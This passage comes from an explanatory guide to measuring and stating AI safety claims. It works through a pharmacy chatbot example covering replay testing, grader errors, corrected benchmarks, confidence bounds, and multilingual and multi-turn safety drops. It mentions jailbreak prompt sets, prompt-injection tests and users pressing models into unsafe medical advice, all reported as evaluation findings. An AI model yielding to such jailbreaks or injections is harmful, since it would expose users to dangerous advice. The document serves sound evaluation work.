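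Watching the registry isn't enough to detect changes in tools, because its entries don't include the tools' definitions. *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (2026) reports that only 3.3% of servers' description texts changed within 30 days, but that figure doesn't measure changes in the tools' behavior, which can only be found by calling them. In *ProbeID* (2026), researchers sent fixed requests to 59 tools three times to see how much the responses normally varied, then repeated them a day later. Four tools' responses had changed by more than their normal variation, though three of those tools belonged to a weather service, whose answers ought to change. The paper concludes that "a pinned version does not pin behavior". A tester who runs such checks has to decide in advance which differences are just fresh data.

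### Freeze, replay or test live

A tester can deal with changing documents and tools in three ways.

| Procedure | Advantage | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Freeze a copy of the documents and services, and test on that | Other people can repeat the test, and the agent can take any path | Storage, licences and upkeep, and the copy drifts away from what users get |
| Record the tools' responses once and replay them in later tests | Cheap and fast, with no effect on real accounts | Works only for calls in the recording |
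| Test live and log everything | Closest to what users get | Nobody can repeat it exactly, calls may have real effects, and answers may leak |

Freezing is the best choice when the tester has the files, as the pharmacy does for its leaflets. Services are harder to freeze because they can have hidden state that affects their answers. In *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, Liu and Lu (2026) took 71 failed runs from AppWorld, a simulated set of apps for testing agents, and reran the agents' recorded code. No model made any decisions during the reruns, but only 42 runs came out the same under the documented settings. When Liu and Lu also reset the random-number generator before each step, 68 did. Most of the extra 26 had differed only in printed output. When they compared just the database changes and test results, the gap between the two setups shrank to four runs, with one case unknown.

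*Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) presents a tool that replays some of an agent's recorded steps and runs the rest live with new code, so that a past failure becomes a regression test. Recording added only 23 microseconds per step. Chawla and Koul tried the tool on six failures with simulated model calls. These trials show that the mechanism works, but they don't measure how often a real model would stay within a recording.

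Replay can fail when the agent changes, because a recording contains only the calls that one agent made and the responses it got. Suppose the pharmacy recorded a run in which the model looked up ibuprofen with ramipril, but after an update the model first looks up ibuprofen with kidney disease. The recording has no response to that call, and if the tester makes one up, the test no longer reflects the real database. A recorded response can also be wrong if an earlier step differed. For example, if the updated agent cancels an order and then lists the orders, the recorded list will still show the cancelled one.

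Even a small chance of departing from the recording at each call adds up over a long task. If each call matches the recording with probability $m$, independently, all $k$ calls in a run match with probability $m^k$. For $m = 0.95$ and $k = 10$, that is about 60%. Discarding the other 40% of runs would bias the result, because it would keep only those in which the agent behaved as it did before. The tester should report how many runs departed from the recording and finish those runs on a frozen copy or live.

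Some replay tools avoid the problem by never letting the agent choose its actions. *AgentReplay* (2026) describes one that follows the recorded path exactly, so it never repeats the agent's outside actions. This works for measuring the speed of serving software, which is the tool's purpose, but it can't show whether a changed agent would act safely.

For a live test, the log should contain each query, the time, the address of each page or service, and the full text that came back, because the content at an address may change. The tester should also use accounts where a mistaken purchase or deletion does no harm.

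### Wording a claim about a live corpus

"The assistant is safe with web search" covers pages that nobody has written yet. A claim about a live corpus should give the dates, the search service and its settings, and what the tester saved. If the pharmacy let its assistant search a medicines regulator's website, it could write:

> The assistant gave dangerous advice on 4 of 240 questions from 3 to 5 November 2026 (UTC), with search of the regulator's website on. The pharmacy saved every page that the assistant retrieved. The result does not cover pages that the regulator added or changed later.

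A tester who wants the result to cover more than one version of the corpus could run the same test on several past versions. If the assistant did equally well with each of the last six months' leaflets, ordinary monthly updates probably don't affect its performance much, though an unusual document still could.

### Updating the pharmacy's leaflets

Suppose that in December the pharmacy revises nine leaflets and adds three, and changes nothing else in the configuration it tested in November.

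| | Tested in November | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval corpus | 1,312 leaflets: `e09c5b18` | 1,315 leaflets: `41b6c2fd` |
| Index | `3d61f8aa` | `a07e93d5` |
| The other fifteen entries | | no change |
| System identifier | `7be2905c` | `2c58d0b6` |

The November result is tied to the old identifier, but the pharmacy can find out how much has changed without calling Heron-3. It can run the 240 test questions through the old and new indexes and compare the passages. Suppose the passages differ for 31 questions. The model would get exactly the same text as before for the other 209, so the November answers are as informative about those questions as they were before the update. The 31 are the obvious ones to repeat first.

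The comparison works because the pharmacy's software searches for the customer's own words. If the model wrote the search query, the query could vary from run to run, and the tester would have to compare several runs.

The 240 questions may also miss the update's main effect. If the three new leaflets are about medicines that the pharmacy didn't sell in November, none of the test questions covers them, and the pharmacy has to write new ones. It can also run a sample of real customers' questions through both indexes to see how many get different passages.

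If the supplier of the drug-interaction database releases an update that week, a live test would combine the effects of the new leaflets and the new database. The pharmacy could first replay the database's November responses to see the effect of the leaflets alone. When a run makes a query with no recorded response, the pharmacy could finish that run on a copy of the old database, if the supplier provides one. The result it publishes should come from a run with both the new leaflets and the new database, because that is the assistant its customers will use.

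## Fixing the graders and the datasets

The pharmacy's test identifier, `52aa0f19`, covers the dataset, the grader and the grader's prompt. A change to any of these can affect the assistant's score even if the assistant stays the same.

### The same answers fail, then pass

Suppose 2% of a system's responses are truly unsafe, and the system passes if its reported unsafe rate is no higher than 2%. Grader A catches 90% of unsafe responses and wrongly flags 1% of safe ones. Grader B catches 70% and wrongly flags 0.2%. The table shows the results when each grades the same 10,000 responses.

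| | Grader A | Grader B |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe responses caught, out of 200 | 180 | 140 |
| Safe responses wrongly flagged, out of 9,800 | 98 | about 20 |
| Reported rate of unsafe responses | 2.78% | 1.60% |
| Result | fail | pass |

B misses 60 unsafe responses, three times as many as A. But B makes fewer mistakes overall, about 80 compared with A's 118, so a tester who replaced A with B might honestly believe they had improved the test.

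Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the general formula for an imperfect grader. If $\theta$ is the true rate of unsafe responses, $s$ is the share of them that the grader catches, and $f$ is the share of safe responses that it wrongly flags, the expected reported rate is

$$p = s\theta + f(1-\theta)$$

When unsafe responses are rare, $f$ matters a great deal, because nearly every response is safe and the grader could wrongly flag any of them. With grader A, even a system that never gave an unsafe response would have a measured unsafe rate of about 1%. Grader A overstates the unsafe rate whenever the true rate is below about 9%, while grader B overstates it only when the true rate is below about 0.7%.

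Solving the formula for $\theta$ gives a correction:

$$\theta = \frac{p-f}{s-f}$$

Both graders' scores then come out at 2%. But the tester has to estimate $s$ and $f$ by comparing the grader's verdicts with human labels. If people label 200 safe responses, grader A should wrongly flag about two of them, but one or three would be unsurprising. One false flag would make the corrected rate 2.5%, and three would make it 1.4%, on the other side of the limit. Unsafe responses are also hard to collect, since a random sample of 200 would contain only about four. Lee and colleagues suggest starting with about ten labelled examples of each kind, then labelling more of whichever kind reduces the uncertainty most.

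A correction for one system's scores may be wrong for another's. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) advises testers to justify using the same human labels to correct several models' scores. Good evidence for this caution comes from *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, in which Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) ran two common graders on 5.27 million responses to jailbreak attempts. The attack success rates measured with the two graders differed by up to 24 points depending on the model and up to 25 points depending on the attack. The gap varied widely even among four models derived from Mistral 7B.

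So freezing the grader doesn't fully protect a comparison. If the pharmacy edits its system prompt and the assistant starts writing shorter answers, the same grader may make more mistakes, or different ones. Beyer and colleagues recommend checking about 100 responses by hand for each new attack or defence.

### The VLA-Arena leaderboard

A faulty grader can also reverse a comparison between two systems. *Rewarding Success as Risk* (Jiang, 2026) audited the leaderboard of VLA-Arena, a set of simulated tasks for vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and instructions into robot movements. The leaderboard lists each model's success rate and average safety cost. The scoring program adds 10 to the cost when one of its checks detects something unsafe, such as a fallen object, and readers take a lower cost to mean a safer model.

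In July 2026, the maintainers rewrote the scoring program and labelled the change a "non-breaking" bug fix. The old program decided whether an object had fallen by comparing its position with a stored starting position that was often wrong. In tasks with moving obstacles, the program stored a random rotation for each object, then loaded a fixed layout without updating the stored rotation. It also read the numbers describing the rotation in the wrong order, so a turn of about 11 degrees could count as a fall, although the intended threshold was about 29 degrees. In tasks with stationary obstacles, the stored position was about 7 cm too high, and any drop of more than 5 cm counted as a fall.

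Jiang tested the check with a robot that never moved and so couldn't knock anything over.

| Objects | Checks | "Fallen" in the old program | "Fallen" in the new program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stationary-obstacle tasks | 1,950 | 1,950 | 0 |
| Moving-obstacle tasks, teapots | 1,560 | 1,352 | 0 |
| Moving-obstacle tasks, mugs | 1,560 | 0 | 0 |
| Hazard-avoidance tasks | 650 | 1 | 0 |

The old program checked for falls only when the robot completed its task, so it could wrongly record a fall only when the model succeeded.

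Jiang then used both programs to score identical recorded runs of two models, π0 and SmolVLA, on the first level of the moving-obstacle tasks.

| | π0 | SmolVLA |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | 500 | 600 |
| Success rate | 89.4% | 36.0% |
| Average cost, old program | 6.36 | 3.92 |
| Average cost, new program | 1.08 | 15.30 |

π0 looks more dangerous under the old scoring program, but SmolVLA looks far more dangerous under the new one, even though the robots' behavior was the same. Leaving the fall charges out of the old program's scores shrinks the gap between the models to 0.15, which is small enough to be due to chance.

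Jiang doesn't present either order as a safety ranking. The new program also counts falls in failed runs, and adds up the robot's contact with obstacles at every step. Almost the whole gap between the models under the new program comes from failed runs, and SmolVLA failed much more often. When the two models succeeded, their costs were nearly the same. Some of the added costs reflect real events, since obstacles usually moved or tipped in the SmolVLA runs where only the new program recorded a contact cost. But nobody has checked either program's costs against people's judgements of safety.

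The reversal also covers only five fixed tasks. If they are treated as a sample of all possible tasks, neither program gives a statistically clear order. On the second level, Jiang used the motionless-robot results to predict the fall penalty the old program would give three models each time they succeeded. The actual penalties were 2% to 7% above the predictions. This confirms that the fault occurs there too, but Jiang doesn't claim that the reversal does.

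Jiang could recognise scores from the old program because, in one group of tasks, its average cost always equals ten times the success rate (as a fraction). Of the leaderboard's 30 entries, 26 fit this pattern, which is consistent with the old code but can't prove which version produced an entry. The installable package and 14 of the project's 18 copies on GitHub still contained the faulty check in November 2026. The new program still stores the wrong positions, but it avoids the problem by checking only whether an object tilts by more than 30 degrees.

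Chatbot testers can run a check like the one with the motionless robot by grading answers for which they already know the right verdict. The pharmacy counts refusals as failures, so its grader should fail all 240 copies of "I can't help with that" and pass nearly all of 240 answers from the pharmacy's own pharmacists. This takes little enough work to repeat after every change to the grader.

### Rewording a grader's prompt

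When the grader is a language model, often called a "judge", small edits to its prompt can matter as much as a bug in a scoring program. In *Prompt-Level Drift as an Operational Monitoring Problem*, a 2026 ICLR workshop paper, Zhu had ChatGPT grade the same eight stored Gemini answers with three versions of a grading prompt.

| Grading prompt | Answers judged to lack the required structure | Average score out of 10 |
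|---|---|---|
| v0 | 8 of 8 | 0 |
| v1 | 0 of 8 | 8 |
| v2 | 0 of 8 | 10 |

Eight answers are too few to show how common such jumps are, and the test was about following a format, not safety. Still, a team tracking the average score across these versions would have seen it rise sharply even though the answers hadn't changed. Zhu advises keeping the grader's version fixed and never pooling scores from different versions.

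Zhang (2026) ran a much larger test on safety itself in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, collecting six models' answers to the 400 harmful requests in the HarmBench benchmark and having Claude Sonnet 4.6 grade them with 12 prompts. All 12 prompts defined harm as specific, usable information that enables the harmful act. They differed in wording, in whether they gave the grader an expert persona, and in whether it had to assess each claim separately.

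| Model that answered | Lowest rate of harmful answers | Highest rate |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 13.3% | 37.5% |
| GLM-5 | 7.9% | 26.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.8% | 21.9% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 3.9% | 17.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.2% | 5.2% |
| MiniMax M2 | 0.0% | 4.2% |

DeepSeek V3 had the highest rate with every prompt, but the order of GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 depended on the wording. Rewording a prompt while keeping its persona and structure moved DeepSeek V3's rate by up to 20.1 points. Persona prompts that called the grader a "seasoned content safety specialist" consistently produced higher rates than those that called it a "senior AI safety evaluator". The two sets of prompts also differed in other words, so the job title may not be the cause.

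Most of the variation seems to come from copyright, which accounted for a quarter of the requests. The rate of harmful answers there varied by 39.6 points, compared with at most 5.4 in any other category. For chemical and biological requests the range was 4.3 points, which is large relative to the average rate of 5.5%. A difference of that size could determine whether a product meets a 2% limit.

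Zhang had no human labels, so the study can't show which prompt was right. It also excluded the 4.6% of verdicts that the software couldn't read. The record should include the rule for unreadable verdicts beside the rule for refusals, because a tester who counted unreadable verdicts as harmful would get a higher rate.

A new grader model can change many individual ratings while barely moving the average. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) compared Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash as graders of about 1,500 chatbot answers and about 1,500 summaries. On a scale from 0 to 1, no average rating moved by more than 0.072, but between 16% and 37% of items got a different rating, depending on the quality being rated. Li calls this a version change, though going from a Pro model to a Flash model is probably a bigger step than most updates. Giving the original grader a stricter prompt had a larger effect, lowering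 the summaries' average overall rating by 0.23 and leaving only 26% of those ratings unchanged.

Li's remedy is an *anchor set*, a collection of human-rated items that the grader regrades regularly. The items and human ratings never change, so a lasting shift in the gap between the grader's ratings and the human ones must come from the grader. The set has to be fairly large to reveal a subtle change. With 200 anchors and one regrading for every five new items, Li's method detected the switch to Gemini 3.5 Flash in all 60 simulated runs on chatbot answers and 50 of 60 on summaries. With 50 anchors and one regrading for every 20 new items, it detected the switch in only 4 of 60 runs on each.

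### Corrected and replaced datasets

The answer key can be wrong too, even in mathematics, where a right answer is easier to define than in safety. On 12 June 2026, the research organisation Epoch AI released a corrected version of FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult mathematics problems. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, the update addressed errors in 42% of the problems.

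| | Problems in version 1 | Corrected | Removed | Problems in version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 300 | 123 | 5 | 295 |
| Tier 4, the hardest | 50 | 12 | 7 | 43 |

The number of known errors had been a poor guide to the real number. In its earlier analysis, *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*, Epoch AI knew of uncorrected errors in only 2% of problems and cautiously assumed that 10% had errors.

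Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026), an article by a consultancy, reports that all scores rose while the order of the models stayed similar. It says GPT-5.5's Tier 4 score rose from about 35% before the update to 72.5% after it, and attributes most of the rise to the corrections. The corrections could explain that much only if they helped on almost every problem they touched. Leaving out two public problems that don't count towards the score, GPT-5.5 went from about 17 correct answers out of 48 to about 30 out of 41. That is about 13 more correct answers, and Epoch AI corrected only 12 Tier 4 problems. Removing seven unsolved problems would lift the score from 35% to 41% without any new correct answers. The later score also came from another organisation's leaderboard, with an error margin of about 7 points, so some of the rise may reflect differences between the runs.

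Label errors are probably more common in datasets that select for difficulty. If the makers of a dataset keep only the items that earlier models were marked wrong on, they also keep items where the models were right and the label was wrong. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) examined image benchmarks of this kind. On a sample of 598 images, accepting corrected labels raised the best model's accuracy by 10.5 points, while the models' ranking changed less.

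Safety datasets have a related problem, because testers often build them from prompts that got past earlier models. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI created a fixed set of jailbreak prompts using attacker models told to jailbreak earlier GPT models. The company notes that it therefore expects lower refusal rates from its earlier models. The test exaggerates Astra's lead because the prompts target its predecessors' weaknesses, though Astra may well be more robust.

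A *split* is a subset of a dataset that testers set aside for a particular purpose, such as a private portion for scoring. Two people can report results on the same benchmark but use different splits. Epoch AI lists this as one possible reason its FrontierMath results for OpenAI's o3 differed from OpenAI's. OpenAI may have used 180 problems from a November 2024 version, whereas Epoch AI used 290 from February 2025. A more powerful harness or more computing time at OpenAI could also explain the difference.

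A dataset may eventually become *saturated*, meaning that nearly every new system scores close to perfect. OpenAI has retired two of its tests of prompt injection, in which somebody hides instructions to the model in a web page or document, because recent models had saturated them. It also introduced harder tests of disallowed content, based on real conversations in which its existing models had not responded ideally, and warns that the error rates on these tests don't represent ordinary traffic. A model can score much lower on the new tests than on the old ones without having become any less safe.

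### The GPT-6 Astra change log

OpenAI published the Astra system card on 3 September 2026 and revised it on three dates that month.

| Date | Changes |
|---|---|
| 9 September | Clarified which alignment tests it had built after training, expanded their limitations, and removed a chart from the section on models that reason about how they will be graded |
| 22 September | Corrected Astra's HealthBench scores for a misconfiguration, noted that it had updated some alignment tests, and added Astra's results on the new versions in an appendix |
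| 29 September | Added an appendix about dots, always-on agents that run on Astra |

Two people who cite Astra's HealthBench score "from the system card" could therefore give different numbers, depending on when they read it. Anyone who quotes a score should include the date of the card's latest revision. The change log doesn't explain what the misconfiguration was or how much the scores changed, so a reader can't tell whether other tests could have had the same fault.

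OpenAI's handling of the alignment tests is more useful to readers. It ran Astra on the updated tests as well, so readers can compare the same model's results on both versions and see how much the new tests alone changed the results.

The card also warns that scores in earlier system cards are generally not directly comparable with its own, because policies, graders and datasets change. A reader comparing Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol should therefore use the Astra card's figures for both models, not the figures in Sol's launch card. Even those figures may not describe the Sol that OpenAI originally released, because comparison figures for older models may come from later versions of those models.

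### Re-scoring and re-running

The right repair depends on whether the stored answers still answer the current question. The changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* describes both situations in January 2026. One Tier 4 problem had a faulty grader, so Epoch AI regraded the stored answers. Another had a mistake in the question, so Epoch AI ran the corrected problem on every model that had scored above 10% on Tier 4. It then adjusted those scores and raised the benchmark's version number.

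| What changed | What to do with earlier results |
|---|---|
| Grader program, model or prompt | Regrade every stored answer with the old and new graders |
| Answer key | Regrade the stored answers to the affected items |
| Items removed | Recalculate earlier scores without them |
| Wording of a question | Run the old systems again on that question |
| Items added, or a new dataset | Run the old systems on the new items |
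| Time, token or tool limits | Run the old systems again under the new limits |

Regrading is possible only if the tester has kept the raw outputs. Scores, pass marks, and answers that software has shortened or cleaned up aren't enough. For each response, the tester should store the full text, any tool calls, the version of the question, and the verdict with the grader's explanation. For agents and robots, Jiang recommends logging the result of every check in every run. Replaying actions later is less reliable, because Jiang found that recorded runs failed to reproduce exactly on a different type of processor.

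Regrading usually takes much less work than testing again, and it works even if the tested system no longer exists. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026), a study of guardrails, regraded all its responses with a new grader without querying the tested models again. Its conclusions about differences between conditions held. The absolute rates depended on the grader, and the paper cautions against comparing them with rates from studies that used a different grader.

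Suppose the pharmacy adopts a new grader in January 2027, after the leaflet update. It reruns its 240 questions and grades the old and new answers with both graders.

| | Old grader | New grader |
|---|---|---|
| Answers from November | 223 passed (92.9%) | 217 passed (90.4%) |
| Answers from January | 226 passed (94.2%) | 220 passed (91.7%) |

Each grader passes three more of the January answers than of the November ones. The pharmacy's published scores still fall from 223 passes to 220, because the new grader passes six fewer answers in each set than the old one. If the pharmacy compared only the published scores, it might blame the new leaflets for the fall. The gain of three in 240 could easily be chance, but there is no sign that the assistant got worse.

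The table doesn't show which grader is right. Suppose the two disagree on ten of the November answers, with the new grader failing eight that the old one passed and passing two that the old one failed. Pharmacists should read all ten without seeing either verdict. They should also read a random sample of the other 230, because both graders may have missed the same dangerous advice. If the new grader is right about most of the ten and the pharmacists find no dangerous advice in the sample that both graders missed, the pharmacy has a good reason to switch.

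The pharmacy should publish the January result under a new test identifier, along with the score the new grader gives the November answers. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* recommends that reports also state whether a score is raw or corrected, how many human labels the correction used, and how often the grader errs in each direction, with confidence intervals.

All of this has to happen while the old grader and the old system are still available. If the provider has retired the old grader, a tester who kept the old answers can still regrade them with the new grader. But if the old system is gone and the questions are new, the old and new results can't be compared, and the tester should start a new series instead of treating them as one.

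## Stating the claim: which users, which uses, which version

With identifiers for both the assistant and the test, the pharmacy can write the sentence that people will quote. "The assistant is safe" won't do, because it covers every version, customer and question there will ever be. A claim that stays within the evidence can follow this template:

> When **[users]** used configuration **[system identifier]** for **[requests]** in **[setting]**, it failed in at most **[rate]** of cases, with **[level]** confidence, as judged by **[grader]** on **[dataset]** between **[dates]**.

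The 240 test questions can't supply the rate. Suppose pharmacists wrote them to cover the mistakes that worry them most, so nobody knows how well they represent what customers ask. The pharmacy therefore runs a second test. It draws 1,000 conversations at random from all those that customers had with the assistant between 9 and 20 November 2026, and the grader finds no dangerous advice in any of them. This doesn't contradict the five bad answers in the first test, since most customers ask easier questions, such as whether to take a tablet with food. The pharmacy can now write:

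> Configuration `7be2905c` gave dangerous advice in at most 0.30% of conversations, with 95% confidence. Customers used the pharmacy's app to ask about medicines, and no pharmacist checked the answers. The grader, `kestrel-2-2026-05-02`, found no dangerous advice in 1,000 conversations drawn at random from 9 to 20 November 2026 (UTC). The test identifier is `d04f7b36`.

If a system is meant to assist a pharmacist, the claim should say so. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) recommends stating whether a system will assist a person or act alone. An agent that is right 90% of the time may be good enough to assist a person but not to act alone.

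Even this careful claim leaves out:

- Other versions. The December leaflet update gave the assistant a new identifier, `2c58d0b6`.
- Changes to the five unknown entries, which wouldn't alter the identifier.
- How bad a failure would be. A slightly high dose of a mild painkiller and a fatal combination of drugs both count as one.
- Refusals. An assistant that refused every question would meet this claim.
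- People who weren't using the app in November, and anyone who deliberately tries to get dangerous advice.
- Dangerous advice that the grader missed. If it catches only 70%, the 0.30% becomes 0.43%.

### What zero failures in 1,000 means

Let $p$ be the probability that a conversation contains dangerous advice. If the conversations are independent, the chance of finding none in $n$ of them is $(1-p)^n$, which shrinks as $p$ grows. The one-sided 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which this chance has fallen to 5%:

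$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. If the true rate were 0.30% or higher, there would be at most a 5% chance that a random sample of 1,000 contained no failures.

| Conversations, all without failures | Upper bound | Failures this allows in 200,000 conversations |
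|---|---|---|
| 250 | 1.2% | about 2,400 |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | about 600 |
| 4,000 | 0.075% | about 150 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | about 20 |

If the assistant has 200,000 conversations a year, a perfect score on 1,000 of them is still consistent with up to about 600 (0.3%) containing dangerous advice, though the true number could be zero. If the grader had found one failure, the upper bound would have been 0.47%.

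Now suppose the app works in four languages and the sample has 250 conversations in each. The upper bound for any one language is about 1.2%, four times the overall figure, so the pharmacy can't promise Polish speakers a failure rate of at most 0.30%. To do that, it would need 1,000 Polish conversations without a failure. Because any of the four bounds could be wrong, the pharmacy also has to raise each one to about 1.7% to be 95% confident in all of them together.

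All of this can be done with a calculator, but only 16% of over 400 published benchmark papers report any statistics, according to *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026).

### Similar, hand-picked and adversarial items

The formula needs items that are independent and representative, and many safety tests have neither.

Suppose the 1,000 conversations were 100 questions, each in ten wordings. An assistant that handles one wording will probably handle the others, so the tester has learned less than they would have from 1,000 unrelated questions. A standard rough correction divides $n$ by $1+(m-1)\rho$, where $m$ is the number of items in each group and $\rho$ measures how strongly results within a group are correlated, from 0 to 1.

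$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{1000}{1 + 9 \times 0.5} \approx 182$$

With $\rho = 0.5$, the upper bound rises from 0.30% to 1.6%. If the ten wordings always pass or fail together, the bound is 3.0%. A tester who has seen no failures can't estimate $\rho$ from the results, so they have to assume a value and report it. Asking the same question several times causes the same problem. Encarnación and colleagues handled this with a statistical model that gives each question its own baseline.

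With hand-picked items, it is unclear what larger group the rate describes. The pharmacists' 240 questions are probably harder than average, which would make the assistant look worse than it is, but the pharmacists could also have overlooked a whole class of medicines. Hand-picked items are more useful if the tester knows how common such questions are. Suppose 5% of customers' questions are as hard as the pharmacists', and the assistant answers 5 in 240 of those badly. These hard questions would produce about 200 bad answers in 200,000 conversations, not counting failures on easier questions.

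A low average rate is little reassurance against an attacker who can keep trying. If each attempt independently has a 0.30% chance of success, someone who makes 1,000 attempts has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attackers also learn from their failures, so their chances are probably higher. This is another reason for a claim about attackers to state how much effort the testers put in.

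### Accuracy on a benchmark and beyond it

A score on 240 questions can describe accuracy on those questions alone or on all questions like them. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, NIST AI 800-3, February 2026) calls the first *benchmark accuracy* and the second *generalized accuracy*.

Both can have the same best estimate, but the uncertainty differs. Let $p_i$ be the probability that the assistant fails question $i$. If a tester asks $n$ questions $m$ times each, the variance of the measured failure rate is

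$$\text{benchmark: } \frac{\overline{p_i(1-p_i)}}{nm} \qquad\qquad \text{generalized: } \frac{\text{Var}(p_i)}{n} + \frac{\text{E}[p_i(1-p_i)]}{nm}$$

where the bar means the average over the questions in the benchmark, and Var and E refer to the whole population of similar questions. Repeating the questions shrinks every term except $\text{Var}(p_i)/n$, which reflects luck in which questions ended up in the test. Only more questions can reduce that.

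Two assistants can both fail 4.2% of the time on 240 questions, asked ten times each. One might fail the same ten questions every time, while the other has a 4.2% chance of failing any question each time it is asked.

| Standard error, in percentage points | Same ten questions | Any question |
|---|---|---|
| For these 240 questions | 0 | 0.4 |
| For all similar questions | 1.3 | 0.4 |

The pharmacy knows exactly how the first assistant does on this test but is less sure how that assistant would do on new questions. But the pharmacy can look at the first assistant's ten failures and perhaps fix them, which it can't do for the second assistant. The Princeton comment recommends reporting this difference, and its researchers run every task five times to measure it.

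Keller and colleagues applied their methods to 22 models on three benchmarks. Two tasks from one benchmark, BIG-Bench Hard, resemble the two assistants. One task is solving word problems about small tables, and the other is judging whether logical arguments are valid. According to NIST's summary of the report, a set of models averaged about 83% on each. The models' answers to any one question were more consistent on the table problems than on the logical arguments, but their performance varied more from question to question.

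On GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, some pairs of models differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. One model can therefore be reliably better on the published questions without good evidence that it would be better on a fresh set. The usual method of dividing the standard deviation of the question scores by $\sqrt{n}$ gives a valid interval for generalized accuracy but one that is too wide for benchmark accuracy. Keller and colleagues prefer a statistical model that estimates each question's difficulty and each system's ability. This gives narrower intervals for generalized accuracy but requires more assumptions about the questions.

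Generalized accuracy still applies only to questions similar to those in the benchmark. No formula extends a result on pharmacists' questions to whatever customers ask. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science notes in its guidance that a wider variety of questions supports a broader conclusion.

### Languages, long conversations and young users

An overall rate can hide much worse results for one group of users. In *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026), the small model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave no unsafe responses to 75 English prompts. When the same prompts were given in five other languages, 35 of its 375 responses were unsafe (9.3%). Even if the 75 prompts were a random sample, the true rate in English could be as high as 3.9%, which is still below the lowest rate in any other language, 6.7% in Tagalog. Another small model graded the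 responses, and no Yoruba speaker checked the six behind the most striking figure, a 24% rate on one set of Yoruba prompts.

Newer models don't all score lower on safety outside English. *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026) compared 14 models' safety scores on English prompts with their scores across four languages. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 scored a perfect 1.00 on both. Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 0.65 to 0.53. A quarter of the second set was English, so the model's average in the other three languages must have been about 0.49. Two DeepSeek models did slightly better on the four-language set. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) found 22 model configurations that were more vulnerable in English than in languages with little training text. A tester therefore can't estimate a model's safety in another language by subtracting a standard amount from its English score.

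*IndicSafe* (Pattnayak and Chowdhuri, 2026) tested models in 12 South Asian languages and reports that verdicts on the same prompt agreed across languages only 12.8% of the time. If this figure counts only prompts with the same verdict in all 12 languages, the disagreement is smaller than it sounds. If the verdict in each language independently matched the prompt's usual verdict 84% of the time, all 12 would match it for only about 12% of prompts.

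Conversation length may matter even more to a pharmacy. *TAF-MED* (2026) tested models in 4,000 three-turn conversations with users who said they meant to treat themselves.

| Turn | Unsafe responses |
|---|---|
| First | 26.4% |
| Second | 63.0% |
| Third | 53.1% |
| At least one of the three | 71.6% |

Of the conversations that began with a safe response, 61.4% later turned unsafe. Someone choosing a model by a first-turn test could also pick the wrong one. One model had a lower unsafe rate than GPT-5.4 Mini on the first turn (25.8% against 33.8%), but 96.2% of its conversations that began safely later turned unsafe, compared with 70.9% for GPT-5.4 Mini. The users in these conversations pressed for advice they shouldn't have been given, so the rates don't apply to ordinary customers. Follow-ups about pharmacies and obtaining medicines were the least likely to produce unsafe advice, but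 they still did so 21.5% of the time after a safe start.

Japanese medical conversations show a similar decline. In *JMedEthicBench* (2026), the median safety score fell from about 9.5 to 5.5 over three turns, and models specialised in medicine dropped below 4.0. A pharmacy might well choose such a model because it seems safer. *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026) followed conversations to a depth of 101 and also found that a safe first answer doesn't guarantee safe later ones.

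There is less evidence about different groups of users. *Raising the Bar for Chinese Adolescent LLM Safety* (2026) tested models on risks to Chinese teenagers. GLM-4-32B ranked sixth on single messages but first in longer conversations. Models did worst on teenagers' personal safety offline, where 51% of scores were negative, compared with 19% for law and public order. These figures compare topics rather than teenagers with adults, but they suggest that a good average score for "young users" could hide a serious weakness.

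The pharmacy's random sample includes long conversations and young customers in their natural proportions, so the 0.30% figure covers them on average. It is weak evidence about either group alone. If only 20 of the 1,000 conversations went beyond ten turns, the upper bound for long conversations is 14%.

### How a safety case records its context

A rate alone doesn't show whether the assistant is safe enough to use. Industries such as aviation and nuclear power make that judgement with a *safety case*, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes its usual parts as claims, evidence, and arguments connecting the two. The pharmacy's top claim might be that its assistant is acceptably safe for customers' medicine questions until the end of January. The result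 from the 1,000 conversations would be one piece of evidence. The argument would have to explain why a rate below 0.30% is acceptable, perhaps because a pharmacist reviews every sale of the riskiest medicines.

Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, drafted a case for a fictional company, RobotCorp, whose programmers want to use a coding agent based on Google's Gemini 2.5. Its top claim is that the agent has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing unacceptable harm over the next three months. The draft pins down what this means:

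| Part of the claim | What the draft records |
|---|---|
| System | Model version, harness and set of permissions |
| Unacceptable harm | A loss above $10 million, any death, or more than one casualty, over the lifetime of products made with the agent |
| Relied on but not assured | The Gemini model as Google supplies it, the internet, other departments, the law |
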